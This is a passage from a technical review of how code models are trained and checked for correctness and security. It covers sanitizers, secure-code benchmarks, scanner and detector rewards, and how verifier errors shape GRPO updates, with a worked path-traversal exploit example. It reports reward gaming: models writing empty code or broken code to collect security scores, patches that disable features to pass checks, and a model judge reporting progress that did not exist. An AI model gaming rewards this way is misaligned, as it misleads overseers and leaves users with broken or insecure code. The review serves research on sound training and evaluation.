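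The improvement may be smaller than it looks, because CodeQL supplied both the feedback and the final score. Many of the findings were not memory errors. The most common serious finding was a failure to check whether `scanf` had read a value, and others were about unused variables. Sriram and colleagues ran KLEE on the final programs, but reported only what share it could analyse (71.2% for CodeLlama after repair), not how many violations it found.

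Newer models write working code much more often, but that code is still often insecure. *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) tested six recent agents on 450 tasks in seven languages, including C and C++. The agents passed the functional tests on 73.6% to 91.3% of tasks. The strongest, Claude Fable 5, wrote code that was both functional and secure on 25.1% of tasks. The benchmark includes many weaknesses that do not involve memory, so its scores are not directly comparable with those of SecureVibeBench.

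### Adding a sanitizer to the reward

A verifier could compile each program twice, once normally and once with ASan and UBSan. It would use the normal build to check the outputs and running time, then repeat the tests on the sanitizer build. A program would receive a reward of 1 only if it passed the tests and triggered no sanitizer report.

Suppose 8 of 16 rollouts pass the tests, but two of those write past the end of an array. With tests alone, GRPO gives all eight an advantage of +1. With the sanitizer, the six clean programs get +1.29 and the two faulty ones get −0.77. Training would discourage the faulty programs if a test reaches the bad write.

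A fuzzer could supply extra inputs, but inputs outside the task's limits may make the verifier reject correct programs, as some of CodeContests' generated tests did. But if the code will receive untrusted input, the author may want it to handle such inputs safely. The fuzzer should also use the same inputs for every rollout in a group so that no program gets harder tests than another.

The reward still has to include the functional tests, just as a reward for speed does. *PurpCode* (2025), which trained models to write safer code, found that models rewarded only for security learned to produce no code. On secure-coding tasks, it then gave the full reward only to answers that contained secure code, and 0.8 to refusals.

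No published training run appears to have rewarded a model specifically for writing C or C++ that triggers no sanitizer reports. The closest is FALCON, which Le, Jang and colleagues (2026) describe in *Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback*. A language model writes scripts that attack the generated program, and the system runs them and records what happens. During training, the system applies fixed rules to the result. A memory error or a sanitizer report counts as a violation, as do signs of 21 other kinds of attack.

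FALCON's reward averages the share of functional tests passed and a security score, which is 0 after a violation and 1 otherwise. Le and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Coder models with GRPO and evaluated them on separate tests of function and security. The 7-billion-parameter model scored 68.7% with FALCON, 57.1% with a reward from static analysis, and 54.5% with a reward from a learned model. With either of the other two rewards, the 3-billion-parameter model's scores on the separate tests eventually fell even as the reward kept rising.

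These scores combine many kinds of weakness, so they do not show how much the sanitizer contributed. The reward gives the full security score to any program that no attack script successfully tests. It also gives 0.5 to a program that fails every functional test but triggers no violation, the same as it gives to one that passes every functional test but has a detected memory error.

*SecureVibe* (Wang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) avoids that tie by giving a reward of 1 for passing both the functional and the security tests, 0.5 for passing only the functional tests, and −0.5 for failing both. This reward requires security tests written for each task. *Learning to Generate Secure Code via Token-Level Rewards* (2026) does cover C and C++, but its reward comes from a teacher model that reads the code.

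Sanitizers already provide rewards for a different task, triggering known bugs. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report on Xiaomi's models, describes training an agent on vulnerabilities found by OSS-Fuzz, Google's fuzzing service for open-source software. The agent receives a project and a description of a bug, and must construct an input that triggers it. Because large C and C++ projects can crash in dozens of ways, the sanitizer's report must match the original in both the type of error and the function where it occurred. This check gives the same result every time and takes very little compute, but it trains the model to find memory errors in existing code and does not directly teach it to avoid them in code it writes.

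Repairing a known bug is closer to writing safe code. The agent in *Root-Cause-Driven Automated Vulnerability Repair* (2026) compiles its patch with ASan, runs the input that caused the crash, and then runs the project's tests. It uses these checks while working on a patch, but they could also serve as a reward. But a patch can pass them without fixing the fault. *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (2026) gives the examples of disabling the affected feature or special-casing that one input, and warns that training on such passes teaches a model to write more such patches. *PatchBench* (2026), a set of 213 C and C++ repair tasks, therefore also runs the patched program on many harmless inputs, with sanitizers on, and checks its output.

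## Security flaws that functional tests do not exercise

A program can be free of memory errors and still let an attacker read private files, run commands or log in as someone else. Functional tests rarely expose such flaws, because they check whether the program gives the right result on the inputs it was written for. A security requirement covers every input that anyone can send, including inputs that the specification rules out, and it forbids certain effects. If V is the set of intended inputs and X is the set of all inputs, the two requirements are:

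- Functional: for every x in V, the program's output on x is correct.
- Security: for every x in X, running the program on x has no forbidden effect.

A program can usually receive far more inputs than its tests cover. It can also have effects that never appear in its output, such as writing files, running commands and sending data elsewhere. An attacker can deliberately choose an input that exposes a flaw, so the program isn't safe just because ordinary users would almost never send that input.

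### An importer and a crafted archive

Wu and colleagues, who built the Last Secure Code Benchmark, mention a document importer that works on ordinary archives but lets a crafted one write files outside the importer's own folder. In Python, it could look like this:

```python
import os, zipfile

def import_archive(archive, folder):
    with zipfile.ZipFile(archive) as z:
        for name in z.namelist():
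            if name.endswith("/"):
                continue
            path = os.path.join(folder, name)
            os.makedirs(os.path.dirname(path), exist_ok=True)
            with open(path, "wb") as f:
                f.write(z.read(name))
```

A ZIP archive stores a name with each file, such as `notes/june.txt`. The importer appends that name to the path of its own folder and writes the file there. But whoever makes the archive chooses the names, and a name may contain `..`, which means the parent folder.

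The two tests below use `tmp_path`, an empty temporary folder that pytest supplies:

```python
def make_zip(path, name, text):
    with zipfile.ZipFile(path, "w") as z:
        z.writestr(name, text)

def test_function(tmp_path):
    make_zip(tmp_path / "a.zip", "notes/june.txt", "hello")
    import_archive(tmp_path / "a.zip", tmp_path / "imports")
    assert (tmp_path / "imports/notes/june.txt").read_text() == "hello"

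def test_security(tmp_path):
    (tmp_path / "settings.txt").write_text("original")
    make_zip(tmp_path / "b.zip", "../settings.txt", "changed")
    try:
        import_archive(tmp_path / "b.zip", tmp_path / "imports")
    except Exception:
        pass
    assert (tmp_path / "settings.txt").read_text() == "original"
```

The importer passes the functional test but fails the security test because it overwrites `settings.txt`, which is outside `imports`. On a real server, the overwritten file could be a password list or a script that runs every night. This weakness is called path traversal (CWE-22).

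Testing one attack is not enough to confirm a repair. An importer that rejects names beginning with `..` passes the security test above, but `notes/../../settings.txt` still escapes the import folder. A name that begins with `/` also escapes, because `os.path.join` then ignores the folder. Checking that the full path starts with `/data/imports` is not enough either, because `/data/imports-old/x` passes that check. A sound repair works out the full path and confirms that the import folder is one of its parent folders.

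The security test accepts any defence that leaves `settings.txt` unchanged, so the importer may raise an error, skip the file or save it under a harmless name. *DUALGAUGE* (Patir, Guo and colleagues, 2025) follows the same principle in a benchmark of 307 tasks. It also shows why comparing outputs may not be enough. Given an unsafe path, two of its example programs return nothing and exit normally, and only a record of the run shows that one tried to open the file while the other rejected the path.

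An importer that does nothing at all would also pass the security test, so a security score means little without a functional one.

Repeated attempts help less with security than with function. If 30% of a model's programs are secure, ten attempts will include at least one secure program 97% of the time. A developer can find a working program among the ten by running tests, but *CIPHER* (2026), a study of cryptographic code, points out that developers cannot reliably identify a secure one without expert review. The study therefore reports how often a single program is vulnerable.

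### The Last Secure Code Benchmark

The Last Secure Code Benchmark (October 2026) measures how often coding agents avoid such flaws when nobody mentions security. It starts from 150 real vulnerabilities, 115 of them publicly catalogued and 35 from Java applications at security experts' own companies. Each vulnerability yields three tasks: filling in a function, writing a whole file, and rebuilding a larger part of the project. The median number of lines removed is about 94 for the function tasks and 2,480 for the largest tasks.

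The agent receives the rest of the project and a specification of what the missing code should do. It can build and run the project but has no network access and never sees the tests. When it stops, the benchmark copies only the permitted files into a fresh container, rebuilds the project and runs two test suites. These average 11.2 functional tests and 6.8 security tests, and the security tests attack the running program.

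Wu and colleagues rewrote the tests that came with the public vulnerabilities because many searched the source code for a word or an error message. To catch any remaining tests of that kind, they pasted the official repair into the vulnerable code as comments, which does not change how the code runs. They discarded any task whose security tests passed on this still-vulnerable code.

The agents usually wrote working code, but most of it kept the vulnerability:

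| Model | Functional | Functional and secure | Share of working code that was secure | Functional and secure after a reminder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 91.1% | 25.1% | 27.6% | Not run |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 89.1% | 24.7% | 27.7% | 46.2% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 89.3% | 22.0% | 24.6% | 37.6% |
| GLM-5.3 | 87.1% | 21.3% | 24.5% | 38.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 73.6% | 18.0% | 24.5% | 19.1% |
| Kimi-K3 | 91.3% | 16.4% | 18.0% | Not run |

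Claude Fable 5 produced 410 working solutions, and 297 of them failed the security tests. Kimi-K3 had the highest functional score and the lowest security score. For 252 of the 450 tasks, none of the six models wrote code that was both functional and secure.

The reminder was one sentence asking for code that was functional, secure and free of plausible vulnerabilities. It raised the combined score by 15 to 22 points for three of the four models tested, with little change in functional scores. These models could therefore write more secure code than they did by default, though they still failed more than half of the tasks.

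Success varied greatly with the type of weakness. The next table pools all six models and all three task sizes, without the reminder.

| Weakness | What an attacker can do | Attempts | Functional and secure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information exposure | Read data that the program should withhold | 144 | 0.7% |
| Server-side request forgery | Make the server fetch an address or file of the attacker's choice | 126 | 2.4% |
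| Code injection | Have the program run text as code | 162 | 4.9% |
| Path traversal | Reach files outside the permitted folder | 324 | 23.1% |
| Operating-system command injection | Add commands to one that the program runs | 216 | 34.7% |
| Use after free | Exploit memory that the program has released | 54 | 61.1% |

Only one attempt in 144 avoided information exposure, and only three in 126 avoided request forgery. Wu and colleagues suggest that models do better when the defence is part of careful coding, such as checking whether a list is empty, and worse when it depends on a policy the specification leaves out, such as which data a user may see. Code injection fits this explanation less well, since a program can often avoid it by not running user-supplied text.

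One request-forgery task came from LocalAI, a program that serves AI models. Users can give the server an address to install a model from. If the address begins with `file://`, the server reads from its own disk. The official fix limits these reads to the models folder. None of the six agents added that check, so in the security tests the server returned files such as `/etc/passwd`, which lists the machine's user accounts.

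In a task similar to the archive example, the agent must write a service that imports a ZIP archive of settings in YAML, a text format. Kimi-K3 wrote 33 checks of its own, found and fixed a problem with corrupt archives, and passed all 14 hidden functional tests. But it failed all four security tests because it used the YAML library's default parser, which creates any Java object named in the uploaded text. An attacker could use this to create files on the server. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol used the library's restricted parser and passed both test suites.

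Every task is built around a known vulnerability, and the selection favoured complicated repairs in large projects, so the low scores do not mean that three-quarters of everyday model-written code is exploitable. But the security tests concentrate on each task's known vulnerability, so some programs counted as secure may have other flaws.

### When test feedback makes a program easier to attack

Coding agents often run tests as they work and repair their code until it passes. *When Talk Isn't Code* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) measured how this affects security in a small study of network software. Fifteen models wrote four kinds of program in Python: a DNS resolver, which looks up internet addresses; a gateway that reassembles split packets; an HTTP forwarder; and a firewall. Each model wrote up to three programs per setting, which faced four to nine attacks.

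In the simplest setting, the model had one attempt and no tests. In the next, it could run five to eight public functional tests and had up to three rounds of repairs. The last setting added a full security specification. The table gives the median share of attacks that succeeded, with the range across models in brackets.

| Program | No tests | Functional test feedback | Test feedback and security specification |
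|---|---|---|---|
| DNS resolver | 24% (10–33%) | 26% (15–37%) | 15% (11–23%) |
| Packet reassembly | 2% (0–9%) | 0% (0–88%) | 0% (0–19%) |
| HTTP forwarder | 0% (0–25%) | 0% (0–42%) | 0% (0–25%) |
| Firewall | 0% | 0% (0–17%) | 0% |

Test feedback hardly changed the typical result, but some models did much worse with it. Attacks on MiniMax-2.5's HTTP forwarders succeeded 25% of the time without test feedback and 42% with it. The difference is probably only two more successes in twelve attacks, so it could be chance. Li and colleagues suggest that repairs made to pass the tests can introduce new weaknesses in the same part of the code.

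The change for Kimi-2.6 is too large to dismiss in this way. A network may split a large packet into fragments, and an attacker can send two fragments marked with the same position. Different machines may then assemble different messages, which can let forbidden content past a filter. The model's instructions included the safe response, which is to discard the whole packet, but Kimi-2.6's three programs sorted the fragments and joined them without checking for overlap. The programs passed every public test, but 22 of 25 attacks on them succeeded. Without tests, no more than 9% of attacks had succeeded against any model's reassembly programs. With the full security specification, only 2 of 27 attacks on Kimi-2.6's programs succeeded.

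Models did not always use the defences they knew about. A DNS resolver can randomly capitalize letters in its queries and reject replies whose capitalization doesn't match, which makes replies harder to forge. Thirteen of the 14 models that wrote resolvers named this defence when asked which checks a resolver needs, but none of their 42 programs included it. Adding one paragraph about it to the specification cut the success rate of the corresponding attack from 100% to 34%.

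These models received feedback while writing code, but their weights did not change. The study therefore shows how functional tests can steer an agent away from secure code within one task, but not what a model learns from training on thousands of them.

### Scanners, learned detectors and executed attacks

Developers who want a model to learn to write secure code can add a security score to the reward. The score can come from a static scanner, a model trained to detect vulnerabilities, or tests that attack the program.

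Many static scanners trace data through source code without running it. They look for a route from an untrusted source, such as a web form, to a dangerous operation, such as a database query, with no safeguard between them. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Generate Quality Code with Program Analysis Feedback*, built scanners of this kind for 18 types of weakness and used them as a reward in their system, REAL. A scanner can check code that no test runs, but it can find only what its rules describe. It can also reward a rewrite that removes the warning but leaves the flaw.

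Learned vulnerability detectors have no fixed rules and can judge a single function that would not compile on its own. In *Secure Code Generation via Online Reinforcement Learning with Vulnerability Reward Model*, Wu, Du and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter detector for a system called SecCoderX. They argue that scanners such as CodeQL are too slow to check thousands of programs per training step and often need code that compiles. Their detector found an average of 81% of the vulnerable samples across four collections, but 41% of its alarms were false.

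Security tests that run the code give the most direct evidence, because an attack either has the forbidden effect or does not. But they cover only attacks that someone has thought of, and a badly written test can reject a good defence. *AuraForge* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) measured how accurate such tests are on 2,450 working solutions to tasks based on past vulnerabilities. The projects' own security tests caught 98.3% of the vulnerable solutions but also rejected 16.7% of the secure ones, mostly because the tests required a detail of the original repair. For example, a test may require an error page when sending the visitor to the login page would also be safe.

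Wang and colleagues had a language model write new tests that check only whether the attack had its effect. These tests caught 98.6% of the vulnerable solutions and rejected 2.8% of the secure ones. Both detection rates may be too high, because when the two suites agreed on a solution, the researchers took their verdict as correct. A flaw that both suites missed would not count as a miss.

Such wrong rejections can stop training on a task. On 33 of the 183 tasks with at least one secure solution, the human-written tests rejected every secure solution. If a reward requires a program to pass those tests, every program in a GRPO group can score zero, and the policy learns nothing from that group.

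| | Static scanner | Learned detector | Executed attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | All the code, but only known patterns | Many languages and weaknesses, including incomplete code | Only the attacks in the suite |
| Speed | Fast for simple rules, slow for deep analysis | One model call per program | One run per attack, plus the work of writing the attacks |
| Typical errors | Flaws outside its rules; warnings about harmless code | Many false alarms; judgments based on how code looks | Attacks nobody wrote; tests tied to one repair |

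Le and colleagues, who built FALCON, compared the errors of several methods on CWEval, a benchmark of 119 tasks. CodeQL missed 66% of the unsafe cases and flagged 18% of the safe ones. GPT-5.2, reading the source code, missed 28% and flagged 50%. FALCON's fixed rules missed 2.6% and flagged 2.3%. However, the rules had the benchmark's own attack inputs, so their error rates do not show how often FALCON would find an attack itself.

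In a second experiment, GPT-5.4-mini revised its programs over five rounds to satisfy one method at a time, using that method's feedback, while hidden tests checked function and security.

| Source of feedback | Change in programs that it rated secure | Change in programs that passed the hidden tests |
|---|---|---|
| FALCON | +33.3 points | +25.2 points |
| CodeQL | +5.0 points | +6.7 points |
| A language model reading the code | +16.0 points | 0 |
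| Attack tests whose expected outputs a language model wrote | +11.8 points | −1.7 points |

The language model that read the code reported steady progress when there was none. The last row shows that running the code is not enough if the expected results are unreliable.

In reinforcement learning, combining reward methods helped only when one of them ran the program. For the 7-billion-parameter model, adding a learned detector to FALCON's reward, which runs the program, raised the score on the hidden tests of function and security from 68.7% to 77.3%. Combining the learned detector with REAL's scanner gave a score of 56.9%, about the same as the scanner alone.

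Le and colleagues had a model read the base model's solutions and write the attacks once, then reused those attacks throughout training to save time. They acknowledge that a policy could therefore learn to resist these attacks but remain vulnerable to others.

### Clean scans of code that does not work

An empty program contains no vulnerabilities, so any detector should rate it secure. In early experiments with REAL, as in PurpCode, a reward for security alone taught the model to write empty code or comments. Yao and colleagues then averaged the detector's score with the share of unit tests passed, and gave a reward of −1 to programs that did not run.

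Averaging does not fully solve the problem if the security score is easy to earn. Sijwali and Saha (2026), in *SecureCodeRL*, trained a model with 1.3 billion parameters on contest problems in Python. The functional score had a weight of 0.6 and the security score a weight of 0.4. The security score came from Bandit, a scanner that looks for risky Python constructs. Because the model solved so few problems, the functional score also gave partial credit:

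| Result | Functional score |
|---|---|
| Syntax error | 0 |
| Valid syntax | 0.2 |
| Runs without an error | 0.4 |
| Prints something | 0.6 |
| Passes k of T tests | 0.6 + 0.4 × k/T |

The pilot evaluated four versions of the model on 20 problems each:

| Version | Valid syntax | Passed at least one test | No Bandit findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 45% | 0% | 100% |
| PPO, simple version | 15% | 0% | 100% |
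| PPO, fresh start | 25% | 0% | 100% |
| PPO, continued from the simple version | 60% | 5% | 100% |

Every version got a perfect security score, although only one of the 80 programs passed any tests. In the simple PPO version, 17 of the 20 programs were not valid Python, but they still counted as free of security flaws. The average total reward was 0.40 or 0.41 for every version, and 0.40 of that came from the security score.

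With 20 problems per version, the pilot is too small to show whether partial credit helps, but it does show that a clean scan is almost meaningless for code that cannot run. Contest problems are also a weak test of security, since they seldom require a database, a password or a file name supplied by an untrusted user. More ambitious code also gives a scanner more to flag. In a separate comparison of three untrained models, the one that solved the most problems (14.3%) had the most Bandit findings, and the one that solved the fewest (1.3%) had the fewest.

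### SecCoderX's reward, step by step

SecCoderX trains without unit tests because writing them for its 24,000 tasks would cost too much. It discourages empty and broken code by comparing each program with what the model wrote before training.

The tasks come from collections of known vulnerabilities. For each vulnerable piece of code, a language model suggests software in which it could plausibly occur, then writes a programming task likely to lead to the same flaw. The model that is about to be trained answers each task once, and this answer becomes the reference. During training, each new program receives four scores:

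1. The format score F is 1 if the code is inside the usual code-block marks, and 0 otherwise.
2. The vulnerability score V is 2 if the detector finds no sign of the weakness that the task was meant to provoke, and 0 otherwise.
3. The length score L is 1 if the program is between 30% shorter and 50% longer than the reference. It is −0.5 if the program is 30% to 50% shorter, and −2 if the length differs by more.
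4. The structure score S, between 0 and 1, measures how closely the program's syntax tree matches the reference's. A syntax tree represents how the parts of a program fit together, and the comparison ignores the names of variables.

The total reward is

F + V + L + V × L × (1 + S).

The last term gives a large bonus to a secure program of about the right length, especially if it keeps the original structure. It turns into a large penalty if the length is wrong. Suppose the reference has 40 lines and a known flaw:

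| New program | V | L | S | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repaired version, 46 lines | 2 | 1 | 0.8 | 7.6 |
| Copy of the reference, still vulnerable | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Secure but 40% shorter | 2 | −0.5 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Empty code block | 2 | −2 | 0 | −3 |
| Secure rewrite, 70 lines | 2 | −2 | 0.5 | −5 |

With only the format and vulnerability scores, the empty block would earn 3, the same as the repaired version and more than the vulnerable copy. With the length score added, it earns far less than either.

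The formula favours small repairs, because a secure rewrite of 70 lines scores lower than an empty block even if it works perfectly. The comparison also does not test whether the program works, so a program that uses the wrong variable but keeps the same structure and length may receive the full reward. If the detector misses the flaw in the vulnerable copy, that copy scores 8, slightly more than the real repair.

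Wu and colleagues compared SecCoderX with two earlier methods. SafeCoder fine-tunes a model on selected secure programs, while ProSec trains a model to prefer repaired code to vulnerable code. The results below are for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder. In the combined score, a secure program counts in proportion to its functional score, and a vulnerable program counts as zero.

| Training | Secure | Functional score | Combined score | HumanEval+ |
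|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.6% | 57.3% | 32.5% | 79.9% |
| ProSec | 48.3% | 37.2% | 20.5% | 59.5% |
| SafeCoder | 43.7% | 40.4% | 20.2% | 62.1% |
| SecCoderX | 54.0% | 56.3% | 35.8% | 82.7% |

SecCoderX improved security with almost no loss of function. The combined scores of the three models tested rose by only 2.0 to 3.5 percentage points, or about 10 to 12% of their original values. The earlier methods reduced the combined score by 14 to 54% because the models' code worked less often, but one of them, SafeCoder, raised CodeLlama's HumanEval+ score from 26.0% to 34.9%.

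Part of the functional score is also uncertain. One of the two security benchmarks has no unit tests, so a language model judged whether its programs worked.

Removing each part of the reward in turn shows what it contributes. Removing the structure score lowered the functional score by 5.6 points and raised the security score by 2.0, so the structure score helps the model keep writing code that works. However, the combined score was slightly higher without it. Removing the length score lowered the security score by 5.7 points, probably because the model had too many kinds of program to explore.

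### Training on functional tests alone

A direct test would be to train a model on functional tests alone and measure how often its programs are vulnerable before and after. No such comparison appears to have been published, so nobody has established whether this kind of training makes code more or less secure.

The closest evidence comes from SecCoderX. When Wu and colleagues removed the vulnerability score from the reward, training raised the share of secure programs only slightly, from 47.6% to 48.1%. But the remaining reward covered just format and length, and a reward for passing tests could have a different effect.

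Comparisons between models also suggest that better coding ability alone does not make a model's code more secure. Patir and colleagues tested 42 model configurations and found that the share of programs that were both correct and secure did not reliably rise with model size, longer reasoning or specialization in code. In the Last Secure Code Benchmark, five of the six models had functional scores ranging from 73.6% to 91.1%, but the share of their working programs that were secure was almost the same, from 24.5% to 27.7%. These models differ in many other ways, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of training on tests.

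If the share of working programs that are secure stayed at about a quarter, a model whose functional score rose from 40% to 80% would write working, secure programs for 20% of tasks, up from 10%. It would also write working programs with a security flaw for 60% of tasks, up from 30%. People are most likely to use programs that pass the tests, including these flawed ones.

A model can produce more working but insecure code even when its training data is chosen for security. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model on solutions that had passed both functional and security tests. On 186 Python tasks, the share of solutions that were functional and secure rose from 2.1% to 5.9%, while the share that worked but failed the security tests rose from 10.8% to 22.1%.

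## How verifier errors enter the training update

If the verifier gives a faulty program a reward of 1, the training update treats that program as a success, whether the error came from a slow program, a stray memory write or an unguarded folder.

### Two false positives in a group of eight

Suppose the policy writes eight programs for one task. Three are correct and pass the tests. Two are wrong but also pass, and the other three are wrong and fail. Five of the eight rewards are therefore 1, and GRPO's formula gives these advantages:

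| Programs | Advantage with this verifier | Advantage with a perfect verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Three correct, accepted | +0.77 | +1.29 |
| Two wrong, accepted | +0.77 | −0.77 |
| Three wrong, rejected | −1.29 | −0.77 |

The two errors change the advantage of every program in the group. Because success looks more common than it is, the correct programs get 40% less reinforcement than they should, and the rejected programs get a larger penalty.

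The five accepted programs get the same advantage, so the update does not favour the correct ones. This applies to any property the tests cannot detect. For example, if two accepted programs differ only in whether they leak memory, training does not directly discourage the leak.

A wrong method that passes the checks may still become more or less common. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom et al., 2026) models a policy as a choice among a few solution methods, each with its own probability. Among methods that earn the same reward, GRPO favours the most common one, because the policy samples it more often and training therefore reinforces it more often. The paper derives this for correct methods, but GRPO uses only the rewards, so the result should hold for any accepted methods. If a correct method produces 60% of the accepted programs and a wrong one produces 40%, the correct method eventually takes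 over in this model, and the wrong one takes over if the shares are reversed.

A real network doesn't learn each method separately. If one task's tests include an empty list, the policy may learn to check for empty lists on other tasks too. Training can also change a property that no test detects if that property is correlated with passing. Programs that handle memory carelessly probably crash more often, so rewarding programs that pass could reduce even the memory errors that tests miss. Such correlations can be harmful, as when training for speed led models to leave out parts of the requested interface.

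A model can therefore sometimes become better than its verifier. But once every attempt at every training task passes, all the advantages are zero and learning stops, even if the programs still have faults.

### Training on filtered programs

The claim is more plausible for a simpler kind of training, in which developers generate many programs, keep those that pass the tests and train a model to imitate them. In *Verification Limits Code LLM Training*, Gureja, Tommasone and colleagues (2025) use the term "verification ceiling" to describe how the tests' coverage and correctness limit the quality of the training data.

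Let s be the share of attempts that are correct, a the share of correct programs that the verifier accepts, and b the share of wrong programs that it accepts. The share of accepted programs that are correct is then

s·a / (s·a + (1 − s)·b)

Suppose 20 of 100 attempts are correct and the verifier accepts all of them, along with 10% of the 80 wrong ones. The training set then has 20 correct programs and 8 wrong ones, so 71% of it is correct. With the same verifier, the figure would be 91% if half the attempts were correct, but only 34% if one in twenty were. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) reports results consistent with this pattern on two Python benchmarks, where weaker models were more likely than stronger ones to write programs that passed the standard tests but failed more thorough ones.

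The 10% is close to the average of 8.27% that *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* reports for its sample of contest problems before adding tests. The median was only 0.60%, so a minority of very weak suites accounts for most of the average. If 20% of attempts are correct and all the correct ones are accepted, a suite at the median would give a training set that is 98% correct, while a suite that accepts 20% of wrong programs would give one that is 56% correct.

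Developers can repeat the process by generating new programs with the trained model and filtering them again. Suppose 71% of the new programs are correct, the same share as in the training set. If the verifier accepts a random 10% of wrong programs, the second filter raises the correct share to 96%. But a fixed test suite gives the same program the same result each time. If the model only reproduces programs from its training set, the suite accepts all the wrong ones again, and the correct share stays at 71%.

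*Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) proved a similar result for linear regression. The verifier has its own estimate of the right answer and accepts only data close enough to it. Repeated training on accepted data can improve the model at first, but eventually moves it to the verifier's estimate, including any bias. A stricter verifier changes how fast this happens but not where the model ends up. The paper's experiments with small image and text models also showed early gains that levelled off or reversed.

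Even one round of filtering needs a reasonably good verifier. *Beyond Model Collapse* (2024) rates verifiers on a scale from 0.5, equivalent to no verification, to 1, a perfect verifier. In its experiments on a numerical prediction task, the trained model outperformed the one that generated its data only when the verifier scored above about 0.6 to 0.65.

For code, the choice of tasks can matter as much as the share of correct programs. Gureja and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 70,000 filtered programs per experiment, plus a fixed set of other data, and averaged three runs. A second model wrote the tests used for filtering. The trained model's average pass@1 (the share of single attempts that succeed) rose by 3 points when the test-writing model could see a candidate solution and was asked to target edge cases. Requiring programs to pass two tests instead of one also added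 about 3 points, but requiring three or four made the results worse. The stricter filter had removed more of the hard problems, partly because some of the tests were wrong.

In a separate experiment, training on sets with more hard problems scored 6 points higher than training on sets with more easy ones, even though programs had to pass only 60% of their tests. When Gureja and colleagues kept the problems the same, training on solutions that passed the tests scored 3 points higher than training on solutions that failed. Correct programs therefore help, but a filter that removes the hard problems can lower the score overall.

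### Youden's index and the direction of learning

Reinforcement learning also uses the rejected programs, so its limit is different. Youden's index, J = a − b in the notation above, determines whether training favours correct programs on average.

A correct program's average reward is a, and a wrong program's is b. In a large group, the mean reward is m = s·a + (1 − s)·b. Subtracting this mean gives:

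- Correct programs: a − m = (1 − s)·J
- Wrong programs: b − m = −s·J

GRPO divides both by the standard deviation of the rewards, σ = √(m(1 − m)). The average advantage of correct programs therefore exceeds that of wrong programs by J/σ.

In the group of eight, the verifier accepted every correct program and two of the five wrong ones, so J is 0.6. The average advantage is +0.77 for the correct programs and −0.46 for the wrong ones, a gap of 1.24 when calculated from the unrounded values. With a perfect verifier, the gap would be 2.07. The standard deviation of the rewards happens to be the same in both cases, so the flawed verifier's gap is exactly 60% of the perfect verifier's.

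Rad and colleagues use this gap to calculate how the policy changes. If w is the share of wrong programs and η is the size of the training steps, w changes at the rate

−η · (J/σ) · w²(1 − w)²

If J is positive, the share of wrong programs falls towards zero. If J is zero, the share only drifts randomly. If J is negative, it rises towards one and the model collapses. The rate of change also approaches zero when nearly all the programs are right or nearly all are wrong, so the policy learns fastest from tasks of intermediate difficulty.

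According to this theory, a verifier with any positive J eventually produces the same policy as a perfect one, only more slowly. Rad and colleagues estimate that training with J = 0.5 takes roughly twice as many steps. This conclusion depends on several assumptions:

- The chance of an error depends only on whether the program is correct, not on how it is wrong.
- The policy already solves the task some of the time.
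- Each update is small, and groups are large enough for chance differences between them to average out.
- Training has no penalty for moving away from a reference model. With such a penalty, the share of wrong programs settles at an intermediate level instead of reaching zero.

The first assumption is the least realistic for a test suite, because wrong programs don't all have the same chance of passing. In the stretch-sum task, the program that starts its best sum at 0 always passes, while one that crashes always fails.

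### The cost of false positives at the same J

Rad and colleagues tested the theory on Python tasks with Qwen2.5-3B. They ran real unit tests on groups of eight programs, then flipped the results at random with fixed probabilities. Each setting had five training runs of 1,410 steps. The table gives average pass@1 on 594 validation problems. Pass@1 was about 12.8% before training.

| J | Wrong programs accepted | Correct programs rejected | Pass@1 after training |
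|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% |

The direction of change matches the theory. The results cannot confirm that noisy training eventually catches up, because the runs ended while the models trained with noise were still behind. The length limit may also have contributed to the collapse at J = −0.1. As a model gets worse, it may write more answers that exceed the limit, and these receive zero reward even if the reasoning was sound.

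The two settings with J = 0.3 differ by 1.4 points, or about eight validation problems. The gap J/σ helps explain why false positives did more harm. When 12.8% of attempts are correct, the verifier with only false negatives accepts about 4% of all programs, so the standard deviation σ is 0.19 and the gap is 1.56. The verifier with only false positives accepts about 74%, so σ is 0.44 and the gap is 0.68.

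The difference is smaller in groups of eight. With only false negatives, about 73% of the groups contain no accepted program and contribute nothing to the update. Averaged over all possible groups, the gap is about 0.75 with only false negatives and 0.60 with only false positives, so false positives still do more harm, but not by a factor of two.

Rad and colleagues instead link the result to their formula for the final stage of training, but the formula predicts the opposite, that the remaining errors disappear faster when there are no false negatives. The experiment also ended long before that stage, when most attempts were still failing.

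### Four patterns of random error

In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) studied whether the grouping of random errors matters. They trained models on MBPP, a set of short Python problems, with three tests per problem and 16 programs per group. The reward was the share of tests passed. They flipped 10% of the test results in each of four patterns, so J for individual test results was always 0.8.

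The table gives the average share of tests passed on 90 validation problems at the end of training, with the number of runs in brackets.

| What each random flip reverses | Qwen3 8B | GLM4 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.884 (4) | 0.884 (3) |
| One test result for one program | 0.852 (2) | 0.864 (1) |
| All test results for one program | 0.863 (2) | 0.835 (1) |
| One test's results for the whole group | 0.881 (2) | 0.869 (1) |
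| All test results for the whole group | 0.883 (6) | 0.895 (3) |

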